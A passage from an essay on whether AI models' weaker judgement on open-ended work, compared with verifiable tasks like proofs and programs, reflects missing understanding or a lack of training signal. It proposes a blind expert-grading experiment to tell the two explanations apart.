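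It is less clear that the gap is growing. Kwa and colleagues at METR found agents improving about equally fast on messy and tidy tasks, although Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest slower progress on real work. Models could also be improving at judgement without yet reaching an employee's standard, and a test that only counts acceptable work would miss that improvement.

The sceptic can explain the gap by saying that judgement requires understanding, while a computer can filter out a model's mistakes in proofs and programs. The gap may also exist because developers have far better ways to train models on verifiable tasks. Reinforcement learning works less well when success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. Anyone could check whether it had, but only after a year, and it would be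 hard to tell from one result which of the model's hundreds of decisions had been good.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by having experts grade many research plans in some fields, training a model on the grades, and testing it on plans in a field it had not practised. If it improved there too, the lack of good training scores was probably a large part of the problem. If it improved only in the fields it had practised, the sceptic's explanation would look more plausible. Experts would have to grade the new plans without knowing who wrote them, and also grade plans by people, since people's judgement can fail outside their own field too.
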